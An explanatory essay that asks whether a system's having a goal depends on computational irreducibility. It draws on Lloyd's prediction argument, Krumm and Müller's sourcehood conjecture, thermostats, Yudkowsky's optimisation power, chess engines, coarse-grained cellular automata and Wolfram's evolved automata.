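Suppose a predictor can find any entry in the table within the time limit. We can use it to build a new decider, g. When g receives question k, it runs the predictor to find decider k's answer to that question, then gives the opposite answer. So g differs from decider 0 on question 0, from decider 1 on question 1, and so on.

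But g is also a decider that meets the deadline, so it has its own number. When g receives the question with that number, it runs the predictor to find out what g will answer, then gives the opposite answer. So the prediction is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor always works. (A careful proof also has to allow g some extra time to run the predictor.) Lloyd uses a theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who showed that g's answers can still be computed in roughly T² steps, which is too slow for the deadline.

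The argument is valid, but Lloyd sometimes claims more than it shows. He says that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computational effort as making them. The proof shows only that each predictor has a hard case, so it doesn't establish his claim about the average. The hard case is also unusual, because g uses a prediction of its own behaviour to do something different, which most people don't do when they make everyday decisions.

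A system with goals can be predictable, and a story Lloyd tells about himself is a good example. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife always knew that he would. Lloyd tells this story to show that a choice can be inscrutable to the person making it but not to others. But he also had a goal, since he wanted the chile rellenos and acted to get them, and his wife could predict this without simulating his brain.

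Lloyd's behaviour as a whole is surely unpredictable, even though this one decision was predictable. But then the claim is only that something with goals must be unpredictable in *some* circumstances, and we would need an argument for why a predictable decision counts as pursuing a goal only because the decision-maker is unpredictable in other circumstances.

### Feeling free and having a goal

Lloyd uses his results to explain why we feel free. He proposes a test in which a decider asks itself four questions: am I a decider, do I use reasoning that a computer could simulate, can I at least partly simulate myself and others, and can I predict my own decisions? A decider that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd thinks that a phone's operating system meets these criteria, though he adds that this doesn't make it conscious.

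*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of a conscious machine. The paper defines free will as the ability to violate physics, which no machine or animal has. But while the machine is still comparing its options, it can rightly claim to have free will, and it exercises free will by choosing the option it believes has the greatest utility. The machine already has preferences when it starts to deliberate. Not knowing what it will choose explains why it feels free, but not where those preferences came from.

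Pursuing a goal may require some ignorance about one's own next move, because if I already knew what I was going to do, I would have no reason to weigh up the options. But a system can be ignorant of its next move without being irreducible. Lloyd observes that a thermostat can't predict its own decisions because it is too simple to model itself, although other people can predict them easily. What a decider can foresee about itself thus depends partly on its ability to examine itself, which a very simple decider lacks.

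### Being the source of one's acts

Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, argue against focusing on how long a prediction takes. They imagine a cook called John who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Suppose physics is deterministic and computable. One night, researchers scan John's apartment in perfect detail, lock the scan and an immensely powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer work out what he will cook.

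The computer may finish before breakfast, or so late that the researchers can only open the safe afterwards. In both cases they might tell John that his feelings that morning made no difference, because the safe's contents depended only on the state of his apartment the night before. Krumm and Müller think that whether the researchers are right depends on whether the computer had to reproduce John's memories and feelings to get the answer, not on how long it took. If it did have to, and if we identify John with the structure of those thoughts rather than with the matter in his brain, then another copy of John was at work in the safe.

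They call this property *computational sourcehood*. A process is the source of its outputs if reproducing them typically requires an almost exact step-by-step simulation of everything that matters to how the process works. Irreducibility implies only that no predictor is much faster than the process. Sourcehood also restricts slow predictors, which must contain a replica of the process however long they take.

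Krumm and Müller conjecture that many processes have this property. To state the conjecture precisely, they compare any Turing machine T with a universal machine U that receives a description of T and reproduces its outputs. Textbook universal machines behave as the conjecture requires. They keep an encoded copy of T's tape and internal state and update it one step at a time, so anyone who knows the encoding can read off what T would be doing. The question is whether *every* universal machine must work this way.

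The conjecture doesn't hold for every T. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that computes a huge prime number on its work tape and then halts without any output. A universal machine can include a special check for this machine and halt at once, producing the same empty output without computing the prime. Adding useless internal states to the original machine gives infinitely many such exceptions. The conjecture therefore has to be about some large class of machines that are neither trivial nor grossly inefficient, and Krumm and Müller don't have a formal definition of this class.

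### What counts as a replica?

It is even harder to say when U contains a replica of T. Krumm and Müller first require that some simple function can read T's successive states from those of U. If "simple" allows any computable function, the requirement becomes empty. For example, suppose U is a clock machine that only counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. A function could take T's input and the number on the clock, and compute T's state after that many steps. That state would count as "read" from the clock, even though the function did all the work of running T, so the clock would simulate every machine.

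The trick still works if the function's running time can grow only in proportion to the amount of material on the tapes, because a clock that marks its tape once per tick provides enough material for the function to run T for one step per mark. A stricter limit would hardly leave the function time to read the tapes.

The same limit can also be too strict. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates T faithfully but encrypts nearly all of T's work tape. For example, if four cells contain 1011 and the key for those cells is 0110, the machine flips the second and third bits and stores 1101. Each bit of the key takes exponentially long to compute, and the machine computes it only when it needs the corresponding cell, then erases it. This machine surely goes through T's computation step by step, but no quick function can read T's whole state from it. Their argument is informal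 and depends on some plausible assumptions about T and the functions that read its state.

This also matters for irreducibility, because Zwirn and Delahaye's definition relies on a helper program that recovers each true row in negligible time. Krumm and Müller note that their own first strategy was similar.

Krumm and Müller's final proposal drops the speed requirement and instead requires the reading function to preserve structure. If two states of T differ only slightly, slightly different states of U should represent them. The clock fails this requirement, because changing a single bit of T's state may require a completely different input or a vastly different time on the clock. But Krumm and Müller have no general definition of "slightly different", and suspect that counting changed bits isn't the right one. They leave the conjecture open.

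Lloyd's lunch example doesn't refute the claim, because the claim is about most inputs to a process, and his wife only had to predict his response to a familiar one. If she had to predict what he would do in thousands of strange situations, perhaps only a replica of him would work.

Even if the conjecture is true, it would apply to many kinds of computation, and Krumm and Müller don't require any of them to pursue a goal. A program that shuffles symbols for no purpose could be the source of its outputs in the same sense that John is the source of his decisions. Sourcehood might help explain what makes a decision *John's*, given that he has wishes about breakfast, but we can't infer from it that he has those wishes.

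Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, doubts that computational irreducibility can even make the decision John's in the fullest sense. On his view, a person isn't the ultimate source of an act if earlier conditions and fixed mechanisms already settle it, however much work it takes to predict the act.

Clech's definition of agency does exclude certain predictions, but for a reason unrelated to computing time. He requires the act itself to be the event that first singles out one of the available possibilities, which it can't be if someone involved in the situation has already predicted it exactly. Lloyd's wife, sitting across the table, seems to have done so. Lloyd's order would then not be an act in Clech's sense, even though Lloyd had the goal of getting lunch. The definition may work as an account of ultimate freedom, but it requires much more than a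 goal. Clech contrasts it with the philosopher Christian List's account of free will in AI, which requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control, but not unpredictability.

### The thermostat

A thermostat is a much simpler counterexample than a person at lunch. Suppose it turns the heating on when a room cools to 19.5 degrees and off when it warms to 20.5. The room warms by half a degree per minute with the heating on and cools by a quarter of a degree per minute with it off. If the heating goes off at minute 0, the temperature falls for four minutes, rises for two, and then repeats this six-minute cycle.

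We can find the temperature at minute 1,000,000 without working through the minutes before it. Dividing 1,000,000 by six leaves a remainder of four, so the room will be at 19.5 degrees. Lloyd similarly points out that a thermostat has two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and that a more capable computer can fully predict what it will do.

The thermostat's behaviour still looks directed at an outcome. If someone opens a window until the room is at 15 degrees and then closes it, the thermostat keeps the heating on for 11 minutes and brings the room back to 20.5. To explain why the heating stayed on for so long this time, it helps to mention the temperature the thermostat maintains.

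Some definitions of agency include thermostats. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a thermostat as its main example. It adopts four conditions: an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Unpredictability is not one of the conditions.

They argue, though, that each condition depends on choices made by the person applying it, so they don't conclude that a thermostat simply has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of doing so, and a rock could count as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from silly ones, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary. That makes the thermostat a less decisive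 counterexample, but it doesn't support the claim that goals require irreducibility unless someone can show that irreducibility is the right principle to choose.

### A goal of its own

The obvious reply is that a thermostat's goal belongs to whoever set it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep themselves or something else in a stable condition, but the standards they maintain have different origins. A user or designer assigns the thermostat its function. An organism's parts produce things that help maintain the system that lets those parts keep working. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat this as one sign among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

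*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) similarly distinguishes an oak, whose growth and reproduction come from its own nature, from a bed, which people make for sleeping on. It groups the objectives of AI systems with the purpose of the bed. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies a stricter test, based on what the thermostat does rather than where its goal comes from. The thermostat keeps a set temperature but only compares the current temperature with it, so the paper classes it as a "delegated system" rather than an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) acknowledges that some approaches in AI count thermostats as agents, but reserves the word for systems that model the world, compare the consequences of different actions and select the best.

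These are reasonable grounds for denying that a thermostat has a goal of its own. They concern where its standard came from or what it can represent and compare, not how easy it is to predict.

We can check this by changing the thermostat's situation without changing its behaviour. Suppose its battery fails for good if the room falls below 10 degrees. The same switching now keeps the thermostat working, so it is a little more like an organism, though it still can't grow or repair its parts. The temperature at minute 1,000,000 is still 19.5 degrees. If having a goal of its own depends on what a system's behaviour does for it, a system can gain one without becoming harder to predict.

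As *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) points out, whether we can predict something depends on which variables we ask about. A defender of irreducibility might say that the thermostat isn't really predictable, because nobody can calculate the path of each air molecule in the room, and those molecules determine exactly when the heating comes on. But although the molecules move chaotically, the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the whole gas by a short formula. The paper uses this as an example of *coarse-graining*, describing a system by a few summary variables and ignoring the finer detail. It goes too far in concluding that irreducibility reflects only our failure to find the relevant variables, since the gas law doesn't tell us where any particular molecule will be.

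This leaves the defender with an awkward choice. If hard-to-predict molecules are enough, then the requirement excludes almost no physical object, not even the clockwork toy. If the requirement applies to the variable that the goal is about, such as the temperature of the room, then success counts against having a goal, because the more reliably a system reaches an outcome, the more easily we can predict it. A good thermostat, for example, makes the room's temperature easy to predict.

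## How can a chess program's moves be unpredictable when its victory is not?

A defender of irreducibility could escape this choice by applying the requirement only to the path a system takes, and allowing the result to be as predictable as we like. Strong chess programs seem to behave this way. Before a game against Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, a weak player can predict that it will win but not what it will do on move 20. As *What is Vingean uncertainty?* explains, the weak player expects Stockfish's moves to be good for unforeseen reasons.

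According to Yudkowsky's *Vingean uncertainty*, as a program gets more intelligent, we become less confident that we can predict its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. This state of knowledge is named after Vernor Vinge, a novelist whose editor rejected a story about a greater-than-human mind, saying that nobody could write it.

### Predicting the end without the steps

Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to argue that a chess program's moves can be unpredictable. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So someone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves.

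Some moves are still easy to predict, such as when there is only one legal way out of check. Yudkowsky allows that the argument can fail in a very simple game, where we may already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect program seems to have a goal as much as Deep Blue does, but anyone who has memorised the best replies can predict nearly all its moves.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* argues that a result can be predictable when the steps towards it are not. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you know enough about your friend to predict that you will arrive, and you would predict the same if your friend lived in another part of the city and took a completely different route. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a coin that somebody turns over every minute. If it starts on heads, it will show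 heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even, and the same shortcut gives its face at any minute along the way.

To predict that you'll arrive, you have to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, knows the city and can plan well enough to get you there. Yudkowsky therefore takes the goal as given and uses it to explain why your arrival is predictable even though the turns aren't. Anyone who hopes to define goals this way has to argue in the opposite direction, inferring that a goal exists from unpredictable steps and a predictable end.

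### Sixty-three bits and a hundredth of a bit

We can measure how far apart the two predictions are. One *bit* is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that a program makes 40 moves in a game, and that each time a weak player thinks any of three moves is equally likely. There are 3⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 12 billion billion. The player's uncertainty about the path is

40 × log₂ 3 ≈ 63 bits.

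If the player also gives the program a 99.9 per cent chance of winning, the uncertainty about whether it will win is

−0.999 log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 log₂ 0.001 ≈ 0.011 bits.

Even in coin tossing, unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable result. The exact sequence of 10,000 fair tosses carries 10,000 bits of uncertainty, but whether the number of heads will be between 4,800 and 5,200 carries only about 0.001 bits, because it almost certainly will be.

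Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue with a player he calls RandomBlue. On every turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Suppose a corridor has 40 locked doors. Three keys hang beside each door, and only one fits. A guide has a list of the right keys and you don't, so you think the guide is equally likely to pick any of the three. You can still be sure that the guide will get through all 40 doors. Someone who picks one key at random at each door has only a 1 in 3⁴⁰ chance of doing so. Your forecast at each door is the same for both of them, but only the guide's choices depend on which key fits.

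The rules of chess determine which moves are good, so a player with unlimited computing power could work out where any sequence of moves leads. Yudkowsky says that you can predict the result without being able to predict the moves only because you lack that power.

Surprises also mean different things in the two games. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above the one you expected, so you suspect its search found something you missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that the move was probably a blunder and that you will win sooner.

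RandomBlue makes it hard to infer a goal from this pattern, because its moves are random and yet it reliably loses to a competent player. We could replace its random numbers with the centre column of rule 30, which would make its path to defeat irreducible if that column is. The defeat would still be predictable, but RandomBlue wouldn't be trying to lose. A program that was trying to lose would give its queen away at once, and would look for ways to lose to weak opponents too.

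### Optimisation power

RandomBlue's defeat doesn't seem like an achievement, because bad play usually leads to defeat. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes a way to measure how much a system achieves. We rank the possible outcomes by some preference and count those that rank at least as high as the one the system reached. *Optimisation power* is the negative base-2 logarithm of their share of all outcomes. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, it works like this:

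| Outcome reached | Outcomes at least as good | Share | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 16th best | 16 | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| 512th best | 512 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 1,024 | 1 | 0 bits |

The score depends on the ranking. If we reverse the ranking, the outcome that scored 10 bits scores zero. If we could choose any ranking, we could give anything a high score. Thirty coin tosses produce some string of heads and tails, and a ranking that puts that string first gives the coin 30 bits of optimisation power.

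Yudkowsky answers that attributing preferences to a mind should shorten the description of what happens. Stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is should take fewer bits than it saves. Saying that a coin wanted to produce a particular string of 30 flips saves nothing, because specifying the string already takes 30 bits.

The baseline, meaning how likely each outcome would be without the optimiser, matters just as much. If the baseline is a player who picks legal moves at random and would beat a certain opponent once in a million games, a win is worth about 20 bits. The same win is worth 2 bits if the baseline is a club player who would beat that opponent one time in four.

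One commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure doesn't account for how many attempts a system needs. Another pointed out that an unlikely outcome can be evidence *against* an optimiser. If we knew that any optimiser in the area would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would suggest there wasn't one, even though chance produces such an outcome only about once in a thousand times. A contributor to *How to measure optimisation power* adds that bits don't measure value. If every solution to a problem is worth between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to get 0.99 and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

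The first of these complaints matters most here. The formula uses the outcome, the ranking and the baseline, but not the steps that led to the outcome. The guide in the corridor scores about 63 bits for opening 40 doors by reading from a list, and an irreducible process that found the same keys would score the same.

### Running a second copy

Yudkowsky's argument concerns what a weaker player can work out, which isn't the same as what anybody could work out by a shortcut. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the necessary qualification, which is that the authors of a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With a machine, predicting them is easy. Someone can install the same version of Stockfish on another computer, let it use a single processor thread, and fix the memory settings and the number of positions it searches. Given the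 same game, the copy will make the same moves. (If the limit is in seconds, or several threads share the search, small differences in timing can change a move.)

So the 63 bits measured the weak player's uncertainty about Stockfish's moves. Someone with a copy of Stockfish no longer has this uncertainty after running it. But running the copy takes as much computation as running the original, so this doesn't show that Stockfish is computationally reducible.

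Nobody has shown that choosing a chess move is computationally irreducible, and chess programmers have found many shortcuts. The simplest way to choose a move is to examine every line of play to a fixed depth, assuming that each side always picks its best move. If there are 35 legal moves in every position, looking ahead three moves by each side means evaluating 35⁶ final positions, or about 1.8 billion. A standard technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that can't affect the choice. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it evaluates only 85,749 of those positions and gets the same result, so most of the full search was unnecessary. Stockfish already uses this technique and others, and there may be more to find.

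Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on boards of any size is *EXPTIME-complete*, which implies that the time needed to work out who wins with perfect play grows exponentially as the board gets larger. This theorem doesn't apply to predicting Stockfish's moves, because Stockfish plays imperfectly and on a board of 64 squares. If it spends one second on a move, a copy can predict that move in about one second.

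Even perfect play has shortcuts in some positions. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build tables that give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns. In one of these positions, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, and a program with the table can look this up.

Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so a table could in principle list Stockfish's reply to each one. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility requires an endless series of outcomes. To apply it to Stockfish, we would first have to say what grows without limit, such as the depth of its search.

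### Predictable from a distance

Cellular automata are a better place to look for irreducible paths with predictable results. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) tried to find simpler summaries of all 256 two-colour rules.

Their method is a form of coarse-graining. They divide a row into blocks of N cells and give each block a single colour according to a fixed scheme. They then look for a new rule that works directly on the blocks. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step.

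Rule 146 is a good example. It makes a cell black if the cell and both neighbours were black, or if the cell was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The patterns it makes look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld use blocks of three, and colour a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Here are three steps of the rule, with the summaries of the first and last rows on the right:

```
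step 0    ... 111 111 111 ...      . 1 1 1 .
step 1    ..1 .11 111 11. 1..
step 2    .1. ..1 111 1.. .1.
step 3    1.1 .1. 111 .1. 1.1      . . 1 . .
```

The summaries follow rule 128, which makes a cell black only if it and both neighbours were black. They follow it because a solid run of three or more black cells loses one cell from each end at every step, and no new run of that length ever forms. So we know that a run of 3,000 black cells will be gone after 1,500 steps, without working out the intricate pattern around it.

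Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and the versions with black and white exchanged. They couldn't tell whether these rules have no summary or their computers were too slow to find one.

Song and Grochow (2020) extended the search to larger blocks in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*. Blocks of seven cells allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ colouring schemes, far too many to try one by one. Their algorithm fills in a scheme gradually and abandons it at the first contradiction, so a laptop could check every summary that turns one two-colour rule into another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 summaries that weren't in the earlier map, all with blocks of five or six cells. They still found none for the same 16 rules, including rule 30.

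These results show that behaviour can look very complicated in detail and still be simple in summary. They are weaker evidence about *irreducible* behaviour, because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256 rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld count only rule 110 as proven irreducible. Their reason is that it is universal, but universality isn't enough under Zwirn and Delahaye's stricter definition.

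The predictable summary of rule 110 is also trivial, as Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge. The rule can never produce the block 01010, so this block can appear only in the starting row. If we colour that block black and every other five-cell block white, the summary is always white after the first row. It predicts only that one pattern will never appear. *Prediction* (2010) therefore goes too far in presenting coarse-grained rule 110 as relatively simple and predictable.

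*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gives a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours whose inventors had left part of its rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by letting cells keep their colour, and could then summarise the automaton with four colours that never change. The summary tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything more complicated.

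They also describe an automaton that combines two others. Each cell holds a letter, which follows rule 110, and a digit, which follows rule 128. Anyone who looks only at the digits sees behaviour that is easy to predict. If rule 110 is irreducible, this proves that a predictable summary and an irreducible process can exist in one system. But in this system the letters and digits don't affect each other.

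### An irreducible path to a predictable result

The chess and automaton examples suggest a better definition, that a system has a goal if its path is irreducible but its result is predictable. This seems to exclude rule 30, since nobody has found a predictable result that most of its pattern leads to. It also allows a reliable system to have a goal, which the simpler definition made difficult.

Yudkowsky similarly suggests in *Measuring Optimization Power* that an explanation in terms of optimisation is better than a mechanical one when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps in detail but can predict a narrow final outcome. He stresses that this depends on the observer, and that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine. *Relative Abstracted Agency* makes this dependence explicit by arranging ways of modelling a system on a spectrum.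 At one end, an observer predicts outcomes from the system's goals and says little about its path, and at the other, the observer simulates the system. How much agency the system has relative to an observer depends on which strategies work best for that observer.

A definition of purpose based on irreducibility seems not to depend on the observer, because even a very powerful mind has to go through the steps of an irreducible path.

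Unfortunately, a gas meets the definition. Suppose a partition confines all the air in an office to one half of the room. If somebody removes the partition, the air soon spreads evenly through the room. According to *Prediction*, an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules, whose motion becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. This unpredictability comes from chaos, but there is separate evidence that the path of a gas is hard to compute even from perfect information.

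Moore and Nordahl (1997), in *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, studied two simple models in which particles move on a grid and collide by fixed rules. They proved that predicting either model for a finite time is equivalent to finding the output of an arbitrary circuit of logic gates. Most computer scientists believe that some computations must be done largely one step at a time, however many processors share the work. If so, no computer can predict these gases much faster than by simulating them.

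This result depends on that belief and concerns the hardest starting arrangements, so it doesn't quite establish irreducibility in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, but it is better evidence of irreducibility than anyone has for Stockfish. *The Computational Complexity of Sandpiles* raises the question of whether such results matter to physicists, who usually care more about bulk properties than about the position of every particle. The definition depends on this contrast, because the path is the detail that is hard to predict and the result is the bulk property that is easy to predict.

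The result is extremely predictable. Once the air has spread out, each molecule is about equally likely to be in either half of the room, and with 10²⁵ molecules, the fraction on the left will almost certainly be within 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 0.5. Yet few people would say that the air has the goal of spreading out.

A defender might reply that the air doesn't reach this result from enough different starting points. In a published conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky says that being good at blending apples doesn't give a blender a goal. He would think differently if it spat out oranges, left the kitchen counter and got hold of apples in several different houses. But the air spreads out whether it starts in either half of the room or in one corner, and it does so again if somebody compresses it.

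A better reply relies on Yudkowsky's word "narrow". About 99.8 per cent of the possible arrangements of the molecules in the room put the left-hand share within the range above. If every arrangement is equally likely in the baseline, reaching that range takes about 0.002 bits of optimisation power, so the target is almost impossible to miss. Stockfish's wins are a much smaller target if the baseline is random play.

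But this depends on the baseline. If we instead treat every possible left-hand share, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely, the range covers only a trillionth of the possibilities, and the same air gets about 40 bits. Counting arrangements seems more natural for a gas, but the definition doesn't require it. Israeli and Goldenfeld similarly concluded that a system's rules limit which summaries work, but that when several do, the choice depends partly on what interests us.

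Requiring a narrow target also doesn't make irreducibility relevant to defining purpose. The requirement excludes the air because the air's target is so large, whatever path the molecules take. The guide in the corridor wants to reach the far end and hits a target of one sequence in 12 billion billion, yet anyone who borrows the list can predict every key.

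## What happens to irreducibility when a system is selected for a purpose?

The air in an office and Stockfish both take hard-to-predict paths to easily predicted results. Stockfish's programmers keep the changes that make it win more games, but nobody chose the laws of gases to make air fill a room. If selecting a system for a purpose changes how it behaves, that change might help distinguish the two cases. In *What's Special about Life?* (2025), Wolfram looks for such a change by evolving cellular automata for various tasks and examining how much disorder remains in the ones that succeed.

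### Breeding an automaton for a task

Wolfram's automata have four colours and start from a single coloured cell. In one task, the row at step 50 must consist of three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow. He starts with a rule under which the pattern dies out immediately, then makes a *point mutation*, a random change to the colour the rule gives for one arrangement of three cells. If the row at step 50 is no further from the target than before, he keeps the mutation. Otherwise he undoes it and tries another.

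A smaller example with two colours shows how mutations add up. Suppose the target for step 2 is the row 11000, with 1 for black and 0 for white, and we start with a rule that turns every cell white:

| Arrangement whose result we change to black | Row at step 2 | Wrong cells | Keep the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 00000 | 2 | |
| 100 | 00001 | 3 | No |
| 001 | 10000 | 1 | Yes |
| 011 | 10000 | 1 | Yes |
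| 010 | 11000 | 0 | Yes |

The change to 011 has no effect until the change to 010 puts two black cells side by side, because the arrangement 011 doesn't occur in the pattern before then. Wolfram's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (2024), which introduced this method, calls such neutral mutations critical because they let single changes build up into larger ones.

The search for the three blocks took about 4,000 steps, including the mutations that Wolfram rejected. He limited many other searches to 10,000 steps, and some of these ended with cells still wrong. He calls the number of mutations it typically takes to find a rule for a target its *mutational complexity*, and estimates it by the median over many searches. Rows with short descriptions, such as a few solid blocks, tend to take fewer mutations.

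### Targets that selection can't reach

Most targets are out of reach however long the search lasts. There are 4⁶⁴ four-colour rules, or about 10³⁸. By step 50 the row is 101 cells wide, which allows 4¹⁰¹ rows, or about 10⁶¹. Each rule produces only one row at step 50, so the rules can produce at most one in about 2 × 10²² of the possible rows. Specifying a rule takes 128 bits and specifying an arbitrary row takes 202, so a rule can produce a row only if the row can be compressed to 128 bits.

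Even a row with a short description may have no rule that produces it. Wolfram lists regularly repeating rows that none of 128 two-colour rules can produce. The search can also get stuck when a suitable rule exists. For one seven-cell target, it succeeded only about a quarter of the time. The other paths led to rules that no acceptable mutation could improve.

To be sure that a suitable rule existed, Wolfram also picked rules at random and used rows they had generated as targets. If the original pattern looked simple, the search readily found a rule that produced the same row, sometimes in quite a different way. If it looked complicated, the best rule after 10,000 steps typically still made many errors. He concludes that this kind of selection can't "break" irreducibility. So it would be very hard to select a system for the purpose of doing what an irreducible process does.

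### Disorder rises, then falls

Wolfram measures disorder by compressing a whole pattern with an ordinary file-compression function and recording the size of the result. Regular patterns shrink much more than disordered ones.

In a typical search, the compressed size starts low, climbs as mutations produce more disordered patterns, and then falls as the row at step 50 approaches the target. Averages over many searches show the same rise and fall for all the target rows he tried. The average number of errors falls throughout, even while the disorder is growing.

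The rise is unsurprising because the starting pattern is almost blank, so it can't become much simpler, and many randomly chosen rules give disordered patterns. The fall is more interesting because the target covers so little of the pattern. A pattern that widens by one cell on each side at every step has 51² = 2,601 cells by step 50, and only 101 of them are in the final row. An automaton could get a perfect score with disorder in the other 96 per cent, but the successful ones usually have much less disorder than most random rules produce. Wolfram describes irreducibility as being "squeezed out".

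Some irreducibility usually remains. Wolfram calls the typical result *mechanoidal behaviour*, in which parts that work like small mechanisms appear alongside contained patches of disorder. The same motifs recur, and different regions operate somewhat independently. When compressed, these patterns tend to be larger than the simple patterns that randomly chosen rules produce, but smaller than the random-looking ones. The rule that produced the three blocks, however, has an almost completely simple final pattern. It met an exact target with hardly any visible irreducibility, which is more evidence that a purpose doesn't require it.

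### Easy targets

Selection doesn't remove much disorder when a goal is undemanding. Wolfram bred automata whose patterns survive for exactly 50 steps and then die out. A few have an obvious mechanism, but most seem to work for no obvious reason. He suggests that the goal isn't strict enough to remove the irreducibility.

He found something similar when he asked for a final row with equal numbers of all four colours, in any order. (With 101 cells, one colour must have an extra cell.) In one solution the numbers are equal at every step, because a mechanism in the pattern keeps them equal. In others they are equal at step 50 but not just before or after it.

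The measure of optimisation power from Yudkowsky's chess discussion gives an estimate of how much easier this target is. If every row is equally likely in the baseline, about one row in 250 has colours this close to equal, so hitting the target takes about 8 bits of optimisation, compared with 202 bits for one exact row. These figures are rough because Wolfram's search mutates rules rather than rows, but they suggest why an automaton can produce nearly equal colours by chance and not an exact row.

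Most of the equal-colour solutions are also fragile. If Wolfram changes one cell, the change typically spreads until the colours are far from equal. He therefore ran a stricter search in which he disturbed the pattern at every stage and kept a mutation only if neither the normal pattern nor the disturbed ones did worse. The exact solutions that survived this search were mostly simple. When he allowed even slightly inexact solutions, more complex behaviour quickly returned.

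If an automaton has equal colours at step 50 but loses them at step 51, and can't recover from one changed cell, it passes through the target without tending towards it. Robust automata are therefore better candidates for having goals than fragile ones, but we also see less irreducibility in the robust ones.

### A messy automaton that always works

Reliability doesn't always require simplicity, though. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026), Wolfram returns to one of his examples from 2002, automata that double the width of their input. Some of the rules that succeed produce disordered patterns before they settle down. He ran one of these rules on inputs up to 100,000 cells wide without a failure, but has no proof that it will never fail.

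Such failures can come without warning. One of Wolfram's small Turing machines adds 1 to every number below 7, but returns 9 for 7. A larger one works for every number up to 62, but returns 72 for 63.

Wolfram can show that another messy doubling rule always works. The pattern has a white boundary that either stays where it is or moves left, so the disorder on its left can't spread past it. The rule could still fail if the boundary stopped for good before the disorder had gone, since the pattern might then repeat forever. He finds that this could happen only if the cells behind the boundary all took on one particular colour. Those cells follow rule 122, one of the 256 two-colour rules. Under rule 122, a pattern containing a black cell has black cells at every later step, so the cells never all take on that colour. The boundary therefore keeps moving until it has removed all the disorder,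 which takes about nine steps for each cell of the input, with fluctuations that look random.

This automaton meets an exact goal for inputs of every width, yet its behaviour is complicated. It is reliable because of a simple fact about its boundary, one of the pockets of reducibility that Wolfram expects any simple purpose to depend on. The complicated behaviour may not be irreducible, since rule 122 sometimes behaves like rule 90, which has a shortcut. Even if it were irreducible, the fact about the boundary would still let us be certain of the result.

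### Does the goal require the complexity?

A search may find a complicated solution because there is no simple one, or because it is bad at finding simple ones. The Wolfram Institute's essay has the best evidence that some goals require complexity. Wolfram examined two-colour automata in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of two neighbours on each side. He checked all the relevant rules, roughly two billion, and found that about 75 million produce patterns that eventually die out. The longest-lived pattern lasts 308 steps and appears random until it happens to stop.

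Wolfram examined every rule, so he can say that no simpler pattern of this kind lasts as long. He infers that the ornate patterns are a "computational necessity" for living more than 100 steps and then dying, not accidents of evolution. But this holds only for rules of this size, because with more colours someone could build a simple counter that ends the pattern at a chosen step.

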